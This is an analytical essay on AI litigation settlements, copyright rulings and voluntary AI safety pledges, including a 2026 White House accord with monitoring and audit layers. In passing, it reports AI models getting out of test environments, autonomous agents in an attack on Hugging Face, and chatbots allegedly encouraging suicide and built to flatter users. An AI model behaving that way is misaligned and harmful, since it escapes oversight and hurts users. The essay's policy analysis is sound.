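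Leverage can also favor the company. Bonta and Jennings could have tried to block a restructuring that OpenAI badly needed to raise money, but OpenAI could pay for a long fight and had thousands of jobs in California. The memorandum mentions those jobs and commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its boards' legal duties. Orson Aguilar, a member of the coalition that opposed the deal, saw it as a sign of the company's tremendous influence. An official who answers to voters may be reluctant to drive a large employer away, but publishing the text at least lets voters see what the official accepted.

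Defenders reply that agencies with few lawyers choose cases they expect to win. David Vladeck, who once ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that his staff would not have brought a close case on data security. He is hardly neutral, but the incentive he describes is real. That incentive applies less to a new technology, because nobody yet knows which cases are close.

A company that thinks the theory is wrong can also refuse to settle, as two did. Hartzog and Solove discussed those challenges in a later article on the limits of the FTC's power. One of them, the hotel group Wyndham, lost in 2015, when the Third Circuit held that the Commission could act against poor data security. The judges thought the Commission's complaints could help warn other companies, but they agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were of little use for working out what the law required.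 The ruling weakens Solove and Hartzog's comparison with common law, though it supports publishing a detailed complaint with every settlement.

In 2018, another appeals court threw out the Commission's order against LabMD, a small medical testing company, because the order told the company to make its security reasonable without specifying how. The ruling came almost five years after the Commission's complaint and long after LabMD had stopped operating.

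## Does a settlement stop the law from developing?

Courts set two precedents because Wyndham and LabMD refused to settle. Most companies settle, and by choosing which cases to settle, they influence which questions reach a judge.

In Issacharoff and Klonoff's account of settlement, each side compares an offer with the likely result of a trial. This assumes that both sides care only about the money in dispute, but a large AI company also has to think about everyone else who might sue it on the same grounds.

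### Why a company might pay more than it owes

A claimant who has a probability p of winning a judgment J and would spend c on a trial will accept any settlement above pJ − c. A defendant with the same costs who cared only about this case would pay up to pJ + c. If J is 100 and c is 10, the defendant's maximum is 20 higher than the claimant's minimum, whether the case is strong or weak.

Now make the defendant a repeat player, a party that expects many similar disputes and so cares about the rule as well as the case at hand. An adverse precedent would cost it V in later cases, and a good one would gain it W. The most it will pay is now:

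p(J + V) − (1 − p)W + c

Suppose V and W are both 200. If the claimant has an 80 percent chance of winning, the claimant's minimum is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and the defendant's maximum is 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 200 + 10 = 210. Both sides would accept any sum from 70 to 210. The defendant might pay twice what it would owe after losing, because settling also avoids the precedent.

If the claimant has only a 20 percent chance of winning, the minimum it will accept falls to 10, and the maximum the defendant will pay is 0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 200 + 10 = −90. The defendant would give up the trial only if someone paid it at least 90, so it litigates. With these numbers, the defendant settles only when the claimant's chance is above 45 percent.

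Ten such cases might include five that the claimant has an 80 percent chance of winning and five with a 20 percent chance. If all ten went to trial, claimants would win about five. If the defendant settled the five strong cases, claimants would win only about one of the five that reached a judge. A lawyer who read the published rulings would probably conclude that such claims usually fail.

Marc Galanter described this strategy in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He contrasted "one-shotters", such as a person hurt in a car accident, with repeat players, such as the driver's insurance company. The injured person mostly wants compensation and has little reason to turn down a good offer for the sake of future claimants. The insurer can "play for rules" by settling cases that might set unfavorable precedents and appealing those that might set favorable ones. Even if every judge decides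 correctly, the body of precedent will still favor the insurer. Luban worried that settlement would leave the public with too few rulings, but on Galanter's account it can also make the remaining rulings unrepresentative.

The claimant may also be a repeat player, such as a newspaper with millions of articles to protect. If the precedent matters as much to the newspaper as to the defendant, the lowest settlement the newspaper will accept becomes p(J + V) − (1 − p)W − c.

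| Claimant's chance of winning | Least a one-time claimant accepts | Least a repeat claimant accepts | Most the defendant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 190 | 210 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 20% | 10 | −110 | −90 |

The defendant can still settle the strong case, but the lowest possible settlement has almost tripled. A newspaper that would pay to avoid a ruling won't file the weak case, so that case probably never reaches a judge, and the defendant loses its easy wins.

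Two repeat players do go to court when they disagree about the odds. Suppose the newspaper thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the defendant thinks the newspaper's chance is 40 percent. If only the 100 were at stake, both would barely accept a settlement of 50. With the precedent also at stake, the newspaper wants at least 90 and the defendant will pay at most 10. George Priest and Benjamin Klein, in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), predicted that when both sides have equal stakes, the cases that reach judgment will mostly be close, and claimants will win about half of them.

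The model overstates how much control a company has over whether a court rules. If a hundred other people have the same claim, paying the first claimant only postpones the ruling until somebody refuses to settle. The company would have to pay every strong claimant to avoid the precedent altogether, and a reputation for paying would attract more of them. A class settlement is the main exception, since it resolves nearly all the claims at once.

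### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use. But he also found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", whether or not it would train on them.

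Alsup scheduled a trial for December 2025 to decide what Anthropic owed for the library. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) put the possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. American copyright law normally sets damages of at least $750 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. For the roughly 482,000 books the settlement covered, that range is about $360 million to $72 billion, so an estimate in the hundreds of billions must include many more works.

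Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. That is about $3,000 per book, four times the usual minimum. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books by the time Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Some authors objected that the sum was too small. Martínez-Olguín thought they were unrealistic about the risks of a trial, but she cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101 million.

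The authors didn't appeal Alsup's ruling on training, and Anthropic didn't appeal his ruling on the library, so neither went to an appeals court. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports an appeal by two law firms, but they want a share of the attorneys' fees.

Alsup's ruling that training on books is fair use binds no other judge, because he was a trial judge. So when Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said after the approval that this "remains the law today", she was right only in a narrow sense. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for an AI developer, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on much more cautious grounds. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the original books. The thirteen authors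 therefore had to win decisively on harm to the market, and they had offered no real evidence of it. Chhabria also criticized Alsup for giving too little weight to the danger that AI-written books would flood the market.

An appeal in *Bartz* could have settled that disagreement for the whole West Coast, and an appeal in *Kadrey* still may. Ta-Nehisi Coates, Junot Díaz and the other authors in *Kadrey* asked Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They argued that judges had already answered a new question differently, as Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported.

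*Bartz* fits the model only in part. Anthropic had good reason to avoid an appeal, which might have overturned a favorable fair use ruling that the whole industry was citing. But the potential damages alone were large enough to explain the settlement. In the model, a defendant cares only about the average result, but a company that could be ruined by the worst result will pay extra to avoid it. The authors, most of whom will probably never bring another copyright suit, could have $3,000 a book fairly soon or wait years for a verdict and an appeal.

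The settlement also left much unresolved. It released claims about Anthropic's past copying, but not about later copying or anything Claude writes. Authors and publishers who opted out are still suing. Anthropic also faces new claimants, including Canadian news publishers who sued on October 19, 2026. They accuse it of scraping their websites and bypassing the technical measures that protected them (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*).

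### How buying licenses can change the law

Private deals can also change the law, even if no judge has decided that they were necessary. James Gibson explained how in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007). The limits of fair use are vague and the penalties for misjudging them are severe, so a cautious film studio will license a brief clip even if it probably doesn't need to. As other studios do the same, a market for such licenses develops. When somebody later uses a clip without paying, the owner can point to this market and claim the missing fee as harm. If a court agrees, the owner's rights have grown without any vote by a legislature, and the next studio has even more reason to pay.

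This can happen because judges deciding fair use weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The last factor can include the market for licenses. Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files, and in 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the company, partly because publishers had set up a clearinghouse that sold licenses for such copying.

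AI companies may be creating the same sort of evidence against themselves. OpenAI argues that it can train on news articles without permission, yet it has bought licenses from publishers such as Axel Springer and News Corp. It can reply that it was paying for other things, such as a steady supply of new articles or permission to display them in ChatGPT. Anthropic paid authors in *Bartz* to settle claims of piracy, not for permission to train. But Mills reports that litigants already cite the payment per book as a benchmark for damages, so the distinction may matter little in practice.

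Critics call the licensing argument circular because every copier could in principle have paid a fee. If the unpaid fee counts as harm, the owner will win on this factor every time. Courts try to avoid this problem by counting only markets that exist or are likely to develop. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for AI training, but Judge Bibas counted them when he ruled against Ross in 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes his conclusion that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough".

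### The Third Circuit's ruling on Ross

The appeal from Bibas's ruling therefore mattered to companies outside legal research. Ross had hired a firm called LegalEase to produce about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the drafters labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then used the memos to train its search engine to find passages that answer legal questions.

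Montgomery-Reeves wrote in September 2026 that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to build a direct competitor. Ross had compared its product with Westlaw in advertisements, and some law firms had switched.

According to Mills, the court also found that a market for headnotes as AI training text was developing rapidly. Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes, and the court did not mind that no outside company had licensed them. This finding goes further than Gibson's account, in which a court can find a market only after cautious companies have bought some licenses.

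Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That overstates the Ross ruling, because judges weigh all four factors together and Ross's attempt to replace Westlaw counted heavily against the company. A chatbot maker can argue that nobody uses its product as a substitute for any particular novel.

The court also did not rule on generative AI, the kind that writes new text or makes new images. According to Law360, it stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) had noted another difference in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. Headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. This difference helps authors, since copyright generally protects a novel more strongly than a summary of a court opinion.

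The case also shows that claimants can benefit from Galanter's strategy. Thomson Reuters owns a vast amount of text and will face this issue again. Ross had stopped selling its product and, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), was bankrupt by the time Bibas ruled. The first appellate precedent on AI training therefore came from a case with unusually good facts for a copyright owner. Thomson Reuters may not have planned this, since it had an obvious reason to sue a rival that copied from it. But a rights holder deciding whom to sue first in order to set a favorable precedent would have looked for a company much like Ross.

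### The New York Times and OpenAI

The dispute in New York is more evenly matched. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers have joined the litigation. They now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If a court made a separate award for each work at the usual minimum of $750, the total would be $8.1 billion.

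At the beginning of November 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on the two sides' motions for summary judgment (a decision without a trial). Microsoft had asked the judge to rule that training on books and news is fair use (Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The publishers replied in October that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). Almost three years of litigation without a settlement is roughly what the model predicts for two repeat players who disagree about their chances of winning.

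The long fight has let many outsiders take part. On October 30 OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that support fair use. Those behind them include the American Council of the Blind, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, the former senator Rick Santorum, and Authors Alliance, which had criticized the Ross ruling a few weeks earlier. The US government also sided with the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose them to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

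OpenAI chose those excerpts to help its case and didn't mention any briefs on the publishers' side. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which had asked to file a brief supporting neither party. Wikimedia thinks that the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably isn't. This distinction is useful, and negotiators for the Times and OpenAI would have had little reason to ask Wikimedia for it.

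A decision on the motions would still be only a trial court ruling, and the losing side could appeal to the court that decided the Texaco case, whose view of licensing markets already binds the trial judge. The Times and OpenAI could also settle at any point before the appeals court rules. If they settled by signing a license, the appeals court would not set a precedent, and other publishers could cite the license as further evidence that a market exists.

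### Character.AI and the Garcia ruling

Families who blame a chatbot for a child's death are much closer to Galanter's one-shotters than publishers are. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI's app, which lets people talk with invented characters.

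Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. She also let Garcia pursue product liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction could matter a great deal to other families, because a person injured by a defective product can often win without proving that the maker was careless, and a design claim makes it harder for the company to rely on free speech.

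Conway was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, and at that stage a judge assumes the complaint's factual claims are true. Her ruling gave other claimants an argument to cite but left the speech question open. Character.AI settled the case before a jury could decide whether the app's design had contributed to Sewell's death or an appeals court could review her reasoning.

Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) dates the settlements to January 2026 and puts the number of lawsuits at five. A company that settles after losing an important early ruling is behaving as the model predicts. But a weak case and bad publicity would also give it reason to settle, and we can't infer which motive it had from one decision. A grieving family may also have good reasons to avoid a trial, whatever the company wants.

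In October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and put itself up for sale, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, so bankruptcy can keep a judge from ruling on a legal question even when nobody settles.

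The bankruptcy court in Delaware will decide whether Character.AI can sell its app and users' data, including their conversation histories, to a newly formed company for $32 million. It will not decide whether a chatbot is a defective product. After state attorneys general objected, Character.AI agreed to leave out data from minors' accounts, but 42 attorneys general still oppose the sale. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7.

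### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Other people kept suing, mostly over ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, filed a wrongful death suit in August 2025, three months after Conway's ruling. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that had helped represent Garcia, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California with other lawyers before adding four more on October 14, 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

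California's courts have combined many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding, so a single judge's rulings can affect many families. An organization like Tech Justice Law is also a repeat player, even when its clients aren't, so it can reuse what it learns and choose which cases to bring first. But clients decide whether to settle. If a family wants to take the money OpenAI offers, their lawyers must let them, however useful a ruling would be to everyone else.

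State governments are harder to persuade with a settlement payment. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own court. These attorneys general answer to voters and expect to deal with AI companies again, so they have a reason to want a precedent.

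Their main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The complaints cite incidents in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted with violence or suicide, encouraged delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing its models to flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people become dependent on them. Iowa has added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack is separate and based on different legal claims.

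These suits may not answer the question that Conway left open. A state can win a deception case by proving that OpenAI misled parents about its product, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising, so the court might never have to decide whether ChatGPT's replies are speech. The claims about manipulative design come closer to raising that question, but nine state courts could answer it differently, and none of their rulings would bind the other states.

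The states may settle too. Bernard and Hendrix compare many of the accusations with those the states made against Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Meta settled that dispute in August 2026. A similar deal with OpenAI would probably be public and could change how ChatGPT treats children across much of the country. A second group of claimants would also have given up the chance of a ruling.

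### Which questions come back

The copyright cases are more reassuring. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counts more than 100 copyright cases against AI companies and finds that most involve fair use. No developer could afford to settle with every claimant, and some claimants are large companies that want a ruling. The *Bartz* settlement delayed an appellate decision on generative AI but didn't prevent one. It may even have encouraged more lawsuits, because lawyers saw that such a case can bring in $1.5 billion for the claimants and $101 million in fees.

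The claims over chatbots are more vulnerable. Most claimants are individuals, and evidence of how a particular app affected a child is costly to collect. When Character.AI settled, later claimants lost the findings a trial might have produced about its design and Google's responsibility. They can use Conway's reasoning, but they have to prove their own facts about a different product. ChatGPT is a general assistant, while Character.AI is built around invented companions, so even a clear ruling on ChatGPT might not show what Character.AI owed its users.

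Settlements in both fields have so far removed particular cases and evidence from the courts, but the broader legal questions remain because other people were willing to raise them. The main drawback is delay, which is serious for products that change every few months. If a court in one of the OpenAI cases decides whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech, the ruling will come more than two years after Garcia filed her suit.

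## Do companies keep promises that no one can enforce?

A family that sues OpenAI over ChatGPT can ask a court to order compensation, but nobody can sue OpenAI just for breaking one of the safety pledges it has signed since 2023. Companies may still keep such promises because they believe in them or because breaking them would be embarrassing, so whether voluntary commitments work is largely an empirical question.

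In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test powerful new models for dangers, to protect the models from theft and to report on their limitations. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left these commitments alone.

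Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to name the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on September 29, 2026. In early December, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles. Under them, developers should make models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. LaCasse writes in *UK secures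 latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they do, their wording is so broad that a breach would be very hard to prove.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Trump posted the September document online under another name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

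Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies had signed earlier pledges, in 2023 and in Seoul. Microsoft later signed the Dumfries House Principles, so it was not avoiding pledges in general.

Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea for the pledge came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had sat together at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then drafted and circulated the text, which Huang and administration officials helped shape. Johnson was there when the idea arose and later promoted the pledge, which makes Gantt's worry that private limits crowd out public ones look somewhat stronger.

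*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Suppose a model in training becomes able to help someone make a chemical weapon. The company's own controls should detect this, because they are supposed to monitor what the model can do and whether it behaves as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. An independent auditor assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three layers. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems, a clause that followed reports by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models getting out of test environments.

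Public companies have their accounts checked in much the same way, but in the United States their auditors work to published standards, and a public board has inspected the audit firms since 2002. The Joint Commitment has no equivalent standards or board. It settles who should check a model but not how safe the model has to be. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which at least required companies to name a point at which they would stop.

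Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the agreement states no consequence for a company that ignores it. Zuckerberg described it as a start, and the text leaves open whether the steps will become law. Londoño, the Cato analyst, welcomed it on similar grounds. However, Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, so even perfect compliance might change little.

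An internal team also helps only if executives listen to it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### The December deadlines

The September text contained no dates. Trump soon appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on five deadlines.

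| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's powers, such as whether it can delay a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who counts as independent, when the audit must end and who may read it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Which "critical areas" it must cover, and when the controls must be working |
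| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is, and whether the public can read it |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What the review must examine; the companies only "will aim" to meet this date |

The dates and commitments come from a White House statement, which Stan (2026) summarized in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out several of the gaps, including the lack of any deadline for finishing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards.

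The deadlines are in an odd order. An auditor has to start by the end of December, but the companies have another month to write the standards for the controls, so the auditor may have nothing definite to audit against for the first few weeks. The board committee could also meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be hardly any compliance to review.

The auditor's job also seems to have changed. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls were working. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December wording as "to monitor model safety". This could mean more work or less, since the auditor could monitor a model's test scores without looking at who inside the company has the authority to stop a release.

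Reporters disagree about whether these dates are binding. LaCasse says they are, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the accord as nonbinding. Semafor's description is better, because a deadline can make a broken promise easier to see but doesn't by itself create consequences for the company that broke it.

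A broken promise may be hard even to detect. The companies agreed to announce their roadmaps, but the White House statement contains no similar promise to name the auditors or publish what they find. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders. Officials would then learn of a bad result, though the public might not.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

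The most thorough evidence concerns the promises made to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the eight commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

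OpenAI scored highest with 25 points out of 30, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff. The average was 53 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent.

The weakest category was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives the category's average score as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, but it ranks last either way. The averages differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, has a zero in one version and full marks in the other.

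These scores measure what companies have disclosed, which may differ from what they have done. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing it and score zero on them. This matters most for the security of model weights. Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their most valuable property and good reasons not to describe how they do it, so the low average probably reflects secrecy as well as neglect.

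Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, but several of them didn't make models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the promise to protect children was too vague for a stricter test.

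The study also can't show that the pledges changed anything. The first seven companies to sign scored well, but Wang and colleagues suspect they signed because they were already doing most of what the White House asked. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require companies to publish it, for example in a report after six months. The December deadlines partly specify that evidence but mostly don't require companies to publish it.

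Companies sometimes hold back even when no enforceable rule requires it. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House signing. But it was already facing intense scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack, and there is little reason to attribute the halt to a pledge.

### Google and the Seoul commitments

The promise to publish a safety framework before February 2025 is easier to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories in Seoul. One of the ten, xAI, met the date with a draft that covered only future models, then missed its own deadline for a finished version by about three months. The European Union and California have since made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers,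 so newer frameworks are weak evidence of what companies do voluntarily.

The best-documented dispute over a breach concerns Google. On March 25, 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety testing. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They cited the promises to be transparent about safety work and to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in testing.

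Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A manager had said in April that the model had no report yet because it was an "experimental" release. The company told *TIME* that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside experts had tested the model, but that the institute had received it only after the release.

The parliamentarians had the stronger case on the purpose of the pledge. Members of the public were already using the model, so calling it experimental was a poor excuse for a month's delay. Google had a reasonable case on the wording, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for a report on a particular model, and companies agreed in it to consider outside tests only "as appropriate". In a lawsuit, a judge would have had to choose between these readings and give reasons, but nobody had the authority to settle this dispute, and both sides could go on believing they were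 right.

### What happened in the chemical industry

To find out whether a pledge changes behavior, researchers need to compare companies that signed with similar companies that didn't, both before and after the pledge. The chemical industry makes this comparison possible. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and chemical companies feared strict new laws. In 1989 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety codes that every member had to accept. The association at first required no outside checks, and in practice it did not expel members that fell short.

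Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that American plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty only if it emitted more than that. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

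Companies with dirtier plants and better-known names were more likely to join the program. After joining, they improved no faster than nonmembers, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. This is surprising because dirty plants usually have more cheap improvements left to make. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a company can benefit from the program's reputation while others do the work.

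Later research complicates this. In two papers from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership increased plants' toxic pollution by about 16 percent but reduced accidents by roughly 70 percent. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, voluntary commitments on AI should work best against dangers that would hurt the developer itself, such as theft of its model, and worst against those that would mainly hurt other people.

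The comparison has limits. Responsible Care covered well over a hundred companies, many of them obscure, whereas the Joint Commitment was signed by six famous companies that reporters follow closely. That should make it harder for one company to neglect its pledge unnoticed. But King and Lenox could do their study only because Congress had passed a law in 1986, also in response to Bhopal, that forced plants to report their emissions. AI has no public inventory of this kind, so it may take much longer to discover that a pledge isn't working.

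### How a pledge can gain legal force

Suppose one of the six companies has hired no auditor by January 1, 2027. The task force could complain and might have informal ways to apply pressure. Anyone else would have to rely on some other source of law, and how much that would help depends a good deal on which part of the pledge the company broke.

The promise to stop models from hacking hardly needs to be enforceable, because unauthorized access to computers is already illegal. Duball describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime statute in the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that the company can't escape liability just because its agents acted autonomously. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, similarly argued that security laws would punish companies that neglect these problems. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage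 is done. The laws also don't cover a company's failure to have an auditor.

Under the FTC Act and similar state consumer protection laws, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The government doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A claim like "we have hired an independent auditor" can be proved false, while "robust internal controls" is probably too vague. The easiest case to bring would be against a company that kept advertising an audit it didn't have. A company that openly announced a delay might well escape liability, because it would be breaking a promise without misleading anyone about the facts.

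Authorities have used these laws against AI companies, mostly over claims about what their products can do. In 2024 the FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The same year Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over claims about how rarely its medical software produced made-up information. The nine state lawsuits accusing OpenAI of unfounded safety claims come closest to applying these laws to a leading developer's safety promises, and they are at an early stage.

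At the federal level, the decision would fall to the FTC. Its chairman, Ferguson, should hear about a missed deadline sooner than most people because he sits on the task force. But he would have to accuse a company over a deal he helps oversee, and Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. State attorneys general have no such ties to the agreement and seem more likely to act.

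Under securities law, companies that sell shares to the public may not mislead investors about anything important to the shares' value. This rule applies to Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, and to the prospectus for Anthropic's first public share offering. Duball notes that the prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a warning partly protects the company, because investors can't easily complain about a risk they read about before buying.

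Courts are also reluctant to treat broad promises as statements of fact. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over a chief executive who had violated the ethics code he publicly promoted. The judges considered the code aspirational, so breaking it did not make it a false statement. The dates agreed in December are more specific than an ethics code, which should help investors who sue, but they would still have to show that the missing auditor mattered to the share price.

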